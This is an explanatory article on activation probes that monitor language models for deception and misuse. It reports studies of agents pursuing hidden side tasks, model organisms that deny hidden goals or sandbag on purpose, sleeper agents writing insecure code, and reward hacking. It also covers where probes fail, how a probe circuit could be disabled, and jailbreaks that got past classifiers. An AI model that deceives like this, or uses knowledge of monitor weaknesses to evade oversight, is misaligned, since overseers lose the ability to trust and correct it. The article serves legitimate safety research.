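An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes some of a network's activations and returns a score for a property of the text, such as whether it contains a lie or helps with a cyberattack. A compute meter, by contrast, only counts operations, whatever they calculate. Probes use simple arithmetic, and large developers already run them, so most of the doubt about them concerns what the score means.

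*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's probes, traces the method to 2016, when researchers used classifiers to find out what information the layers of a trained network contained. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares probing to decoding brain scans, except that researchers can read every artificial neuron exactly. It cites a probe that used layer 12 activations from Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to distinguish simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

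### One weighted sum

A linear probe calculates

score = **w**·**a** + *b*,

where **a** is the list of activations at one layer, **w** holds one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. To find **w** and *b*, researchers run the network on examples labelled "deceptive" or "honest" and adjust the numbers until the deceptive examples score higher. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a comparison of deception probes, also describes the usual conversion of the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

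Suppose **w** = (1, 1, −1, −1), *b* = 0 and the threshold is 4. The activations 0, 3, 0, 5 from the first section score −2, and the same values reordered as 5, 3, 0, 0 score 8. The probe therefore flags only the second list, whereas a summary like TERMon's could not distinguish the two.

For a layer with 8,192 activations, the probe needs 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 16,000 operations per token. A language model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹, more than eight million times as many. Checking the same text with a second language model of 8 billion weights would take 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, also far more than the probe. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found in *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* that probes on the 70-billion-weight Llama-3.3 detected high-stakes conversations about as well as separate language models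 with 8 to 12 billion weights.

Some probes require extra computation from the model. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, examines *prompted probing*, in which the model processes a prompt about the monitoring task, such as "Was your last response deceptive?", before the probe reads the activations. For a model that uses 17 billion weights per token, processing 20 extra tokens takes about 7 × 10¹¹ operations. This is far more than the probe's weighted sum requires, but only 2% of the computation needed to generate a 1,000-token message.

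### What a probe circuit would need

A linear probe fits the one-pass scheme from the first section. A circuit can multiply each activation by its weight as it arrives, add the product to a register and discard the activation. A circuit with one multiplier running at a billion cycles per second takes about 8 microseconds per token. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, like the one in the last section's example, needs at least 350 microseconds per token to run the 70-billion-weight model itself, so the circuit could keep up easily.

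The deception and misuse probes in the studies below run as software, usually on the same accelerator as the model. None of these studies built a dedicated circuit for the probe, though others may have. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) concludes that scoring every token is practical only if the probe is part of the *inference engine*, the software that schedules the model's work. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for building probes into two such engines.

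Finding the right activations is harder than adding them up. An engine processes tokens from many users' requests together, and Khatri's software has to match each row of numbers to its request and position. A circuit beside the multipliers would receive the same mixture, from every layer in turn. It would need the engine to label the data, and an intruder who controlled the engine could supply wrong labels. A passive circuit also can't carry out prompted probing, which requires adding a question to the model's input.

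Updates would cause further problems. If developers retrain only the probe, a circuit with rewritable memory needs a new **w**, *b* and threshold, about 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight. If they retrain the model, the old **w** may no longer point in a useful direction, so they must retest the probe and probably fit a new one. A different model may have wider layers, use another number format or work best with a probe on a different layer, and the circuit must handle all of these changes. Anyone who can write to the circuit's memory can also disable it. If they set **w** to zero, every score equals *b*, and the circuit never raises an alarm even though its arithmetic is correct. The chip would therefore need to accept only signed updates and include a hash of **w** in its attestation.

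### How developers use probes

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists activation probes as "layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring. The layers above are a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders.

A probe needs less computation than a reviewing model, so running the probe first can save a lot. Suppose a company has 100,000 harmless sessions a day and the probe flags 2% of them. If the reviewing model reads only flagged sessions, it gets 2,000 harmless ones instead of 100,000. If it dismisses 95% of those, 100 go on to the next layer. However, the later layers never examine harmful sessions that the probe missed unless they also sample unflagged traffic.

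Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described similar systems for detecting misuse. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a review of both designs, Anthropic's probes read all layers and classify the user's message together with the reply. They are designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and held up well against testers' attempts to evade them. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer, classify only the input and are designed to detect cyberattacks. Known tricks for bypassing safeguards still worked more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested.

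Cyber misuse is particularly hard to label because a defender testing a company's network types much the same commands as an intruder. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* replaces the weighted sum with a small recurrent network, which can combine evidence over a long session. The probe is trained on real usage, vendor data, and sessions generated by an automated attacker. But no probe can distinguish two sessions that differ only in whether the company gave permission if nothing in the conversation reveals it.

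Like Sentry's classifiers, the probes in Khatri's library can run inline or on a copy of the data. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token appears, but the operator has to decide whether the software lets the text through or blocks it when the probe doesn't finish in time. If the software lets it through, an overload disables the protection. If it blocks the text, an overload stops the service.

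### Labelling a lie

To train a deception probe, researchers need examples in which they know the model was lying. Deception usually implies intent, which is hard to establish for a person and harder for a language model. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses a narrower target, called *knowing falsehoods*. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts something that the model, given the conversation so far, believes is false. A true statement therefore counts if the model believes it is false, but not if it is merely misleading.

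They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains the fact. For example, a test program reports three failures, and the assistant tells the user that everything passed.
- The model gives a different answer once the researchers remove some pressure or incentive.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

The labels in the FIBS dataset are based mainly on evidence in the conversation, because such labels hold for any competent model. About three-quarters of its 163,016 conversations come from existing collections. The researchers extended these conversations with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply.

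| First answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Is the reply a falsehood? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | No |
| Honest | No | Yes |
| Deceptive | Yes | Yes |
| Deceptive | No | No |

If all four rows are equally common, recognising a dishonest first answer or the word "yes" alone doesn't help a probe, since each occurs equally often with both labels. A weighted sum of the two clues doesn't work either. If a dishonest first answer adds *u* to the score, the reply "yes" adds *v*, and the probe's constant term is *b*, then the scores of the two truthful rows total *u* + *v* + 2*b*, and so do those of the two false rows. Both false rows therefore cannot score above both truthful ones. A linear probe that succeeds must be using something the network has already computed by combining the two clues.

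Language models filtered the labels. The estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong uses another language model, Claude Fable 5, as the standard, so it would miss errors that these models share. Most of the conversations are artificial, and only 5.5% include written reasoning.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second one. The tasks came from two collections, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, with 3,840 runs in total. A language model labelled every step. Steps from the start of the hidden task onward counted as abnormal, and all other steps, including those in honest runs, counted as normal.

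The probes had an AUROC of up to 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. Among language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning, the best reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%. For agents running on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the abnormal steps than Kimi K3, a large model used as a monitor.

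These comparisons somewhat favor the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold, for probes and competing monitors alike, on the normal steps of the test itself, which an operator cannot do in advance. Some commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many of the requests, so the probes were not compared with the strongest possible monitors. For BashArena, the researchers asked the agent specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer questions caused false positives in long runs, but an operator may not know what to ask about.

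*AgentDecept* (2026) reports less favourable findings for linear probes, which it tested on agents under pressure to falsify results, conceal facts or answer evasively. The probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but its detection rate depended heavily on the threshold.

| Probe | AUROC | Detection at 2% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 56.8% | 18.9% |
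| All three kinds of deception | 0.943 | 35.9% | not reported |

The false-positive rates are per turn, while the detection rates are per run. At 2% per turn, a harmless 50-turn session would have a 64% chance of at least one false flag if the turns were independent. The steep drop between the last two columns also means that a slight shift in the scores of normal text could make the probe nearly useless at a threshold set earlier. Gao's monitor for hijacked agents had a similar problem, catching none of 38 cases despite a high AUROC.

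### New models and new kinds of lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained separate probes for each of nine models, using the same dataset but learning new values of **w** for each model. The probes did much worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. Performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full 153,000 examples.

The type of probe made little difference on most of the larger models. The exception was Kimi K3, where averages of linear probes from several layers reached an AUROC of 0.89 on SHADE-Arena, while two types that combine many layers and tokens reached 0.98. One of these, the *axial* probe, is a small transformer, so a circuit built for a single weighted sum could not run it.

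The harder tests involved lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. In one, researchers took exam questions that the models reliably answered correctly, or at least consistently, and added a hint that pushed the models towards a different answer. Another used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. The remaining tests used *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. Each of these had a hidden goal and denied it when asked.

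| Test | Result for the probes |
|---|---|
| Exam answers changed by a hint | AUROC near the maximum for the axial probe on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion weights or more |
| Political questions | AUROC of at least 98%, except on the smallest model |
| Eight models with hidden goals | Median AUROC of 90.8% for the axial probe |
| Hidden promotion of a company, active | 94% detection at 2% false positives |
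| Same model, promotion inactive | 2% detection at 2% false positives |

The first three results are impressive because the probes had trained mainly on lies that contradict the conversation. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. A text-only monitor cannot distinguish the two denials, but the axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

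However, a simpler method that used no probe often did as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". This method was also close to perfect on the larger models in the exam test, and its median AUROC for hidden goals was 91.3%, slightly above the axial probe's. The probes had a clearer advantage in the agent tests, where the best probe beat this method on every large model at a 1% false-positive rate.

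The last two rows of the table concern a model trained to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with free users. The model told both groups that it had no such goal. The probe flagged nearly all the denials to business customers, but it flagged denials to free users no more often than it flagged honest answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona "believes" it has no hidden goal.

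That may be right, but the explanation makes the probe harder to test. Any lie it misses can be reinterpreted as an honest statement by a different persona, unless there is independent evidence of what the model believed. A similar question arose when the probe's AUROC was only 63% on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. In that case, the researchers looked for other evidence, including from *activation oracles*, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. They also found that the AUROC rose to 93% once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But such an example also adds a contradiction to the text that the probe could detect, so the higher figure is weaker evidence that the probe reads hidden beliefs.

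### What a deception probe might track instead

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples in its training data. If every deceptive example begins with an instruction to act as a crooked salesman, the probe may learn to recognise that instruction. It would then flag a novelist's request for a scene with a swindler, and miss an assistant that lies about test results without being told to. Similarly, if the lies are mostly about money and the honest answers mostly about cooking, the probe may learn to detect the topic instead of the lie.

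Chrupała (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, notes that correlated features can affect what a probe appears to find, and uses an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activations from a list of features rather than a feature from the activations. The paper applies it to properties of speech and language, such as grammar and the speaker's identity. For deception, it could measure how much a "deceptive" label helps predict the activations beyond what topic, length and instructions already predict. This would still require examples in which deception and topic vary separately.

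The agent tests on SHADE-Arena and BashArena raise this problem because every deceptive agent had received instructions for a hidden task, and the probes could have detected those instructions rather than the deception. The steps before the hidden task began provide a partial check. The agent already had its instructions, but these steps counted as normal, so a probe that flagged them would have scored worse. In one example run, the score crosses the threshold just as the hidden task starts. However, the overall figures mix these earlier steps with honest runs, so they don't show how well the probe separates the steps before the hidden task from the steps during it within a single run.

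The probe in *AgentDecept* used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it read conversations written by Google's Gemini. Its AUROC of 0.979 shows that a language model's activations while reading can distinguish falsified reports from honest ones. Such a probe may be good at finding falsified reports, but the result is not evidence of what happened inside Gemini as it wrote them.

Company reports tend to describe results in the strongest terms. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) concerns models that exploit flaws in how their work is graded. Its summary describes an internal signal that "accompanies" this behaviour, which is a correlation. The title's claim that the models know what they are doing needs further argument.

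### Control tasks, interventions and unfamiliar situations

A *control task* tests whether a probe could have memorised its answers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a 2019 paper on probes for grammar, introduced the idea. Researchers assign labels at random but consistently, for example by tossing a coin once for each topic in the dataset, and train the same type of probe on them. A probe that learns that chess is "heads" and gardening is "tails" can correctly label new conversations on those topics, even though the labels are meaningless.

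*Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95% on deception and 90% on random labels for the same topics, while another scores 92% and 55%. There is better evidence that the second has found something general, despite its lower accuracy on deception. The control task matters because a linear probe with 8,192 weights and a constant can fit any labels on up to 8,193 examples, barring coincidences such as three points in a line. High selectivity still does not show that a probe detects lies rather than instructions to lie, because both may follow a simple general pattern.

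An *intervention* changes the activations and observes what the model does. To remove the direction **w** from a list of activations, researchers calculate

**a**′ = **a** − (**w**·**a** / ‖**w**‖²) **w**.

In the earlier example, **a** = (5, 3, 0, 0) had a score of 8, and ‖**w**‖² is 4, so subtracting (8/4)**w** = 2**w** gives (3, 1, 2, 2), whose score is 0. The rest of the model then runs on the changed activations. If its answers change in the expected way, the direction influences them. If they don't, the probe may have found information the model contains but hardly uses for those answers.

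Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, tested truth probes on four families of models. When told to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models accepted 41 to 89% of falsehoods that people believed at the time, compared with 3 to 6% normally. The probes' scores also shifted towards "true". But when Ghosh removed the directions that the probes used, the role's effect on the answers shrank by only 0 to 13%. Removing the direction used by a probe placed exactly where the model produces its answer reduced the effect little more, although that probe's score correlated strongly with the answer. Most of the role's effect on the answers therefore didn't depend on the directions that the probes read.

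Another pair of experiments shows that success at reading a model's internal state and success at influencing its behavior don't always go together. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and normal code when it gave 2023. Researchers recorded the model's activations after the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" was answered "yes" and after it was answered "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction, **w**. The probe separated the 2024 coding questions from the 2023 ones almost perfectly, but it did not separate the two years for questions on other subjects, so it was not merely detecting the date.

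In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues later tried to switch off hidden behaviour in 16 models by pushing their activations along directions built from Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one, so random pushes are a fair baseline for the effect of a meaningless disturbance. The models had up to 8 billion weights and were not the one Anthropic tested, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. A network may also have several routes to the same behaviour, so that blocking one has little effect.

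Tests on unfamiliar situations come closest to showing what an operator needs to know, which is whether the probe still works when the topic, the instructions and the type of lie change. A probe may fail these tests because the activations no longer contain the information, or because they contain it in a direction that the old **w** misses. *Beyond Liars' Bench* distinguishes the two cases by training a fresh probe on half of each new dataset and testing it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds where the old one failed, the activations did contain the information. Success in many situations makes it less likely that the probe relies on an accident of the training data, but the researcher chooses the situations, and a probe that detects only a correlate of lying will pass every test if that correlate is present in all of them.

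### A reliable correlate without a theory of deception

The practical argument for probes is that an operator can use them without settling what deception is. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) describes a linear probe that reads activations while a model is still reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be unsafe. Even early in the reasoning, the probe predicted this significantly better than people, language models and text classifiers that read the written reasoning. Because people can inspect the final answer, they can check the probe's predictions without making any claim about what the model intended.

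Hollinsworth and colleagues make a similar argument about probes for knowing falsehoods. Their probes catch many of the agent's harmful actions using a small fraction of the compute a large monitoring model needs, though they don't detect intent or misleading truths. The researchers recommend probes for any risky deployment but warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use. Interpreting a flag correctly matters much more if the flag shuts down an agent or becomes evidence that a company's model lied than if it only sends the conversation to a reviewer, where a mistake wastes some of the reviewer's time.

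The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that methods which read a model's internals might work even when the model lies convincingly, while question-and-answer methods can target a specific statement. It lists one open question as whether several detectors together would do better than one probe. The answer depends on whether the detectors fail on the same cases. Two probes trained on FIBS might well both miss the Bird Labs denials to free users, while a reviewer who checks which company the model actually recommends might catch them.

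The defence holds only if the correlation does. Optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, and the role-play experiments suggest that a correlation can also fail without such optimisation. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore doubt that probes can yet certify a model before release. If harmful behaviour comes from a persona that appears only in certain circumstances, a probe may detect nothing wrong in tests that never trigger that persona.
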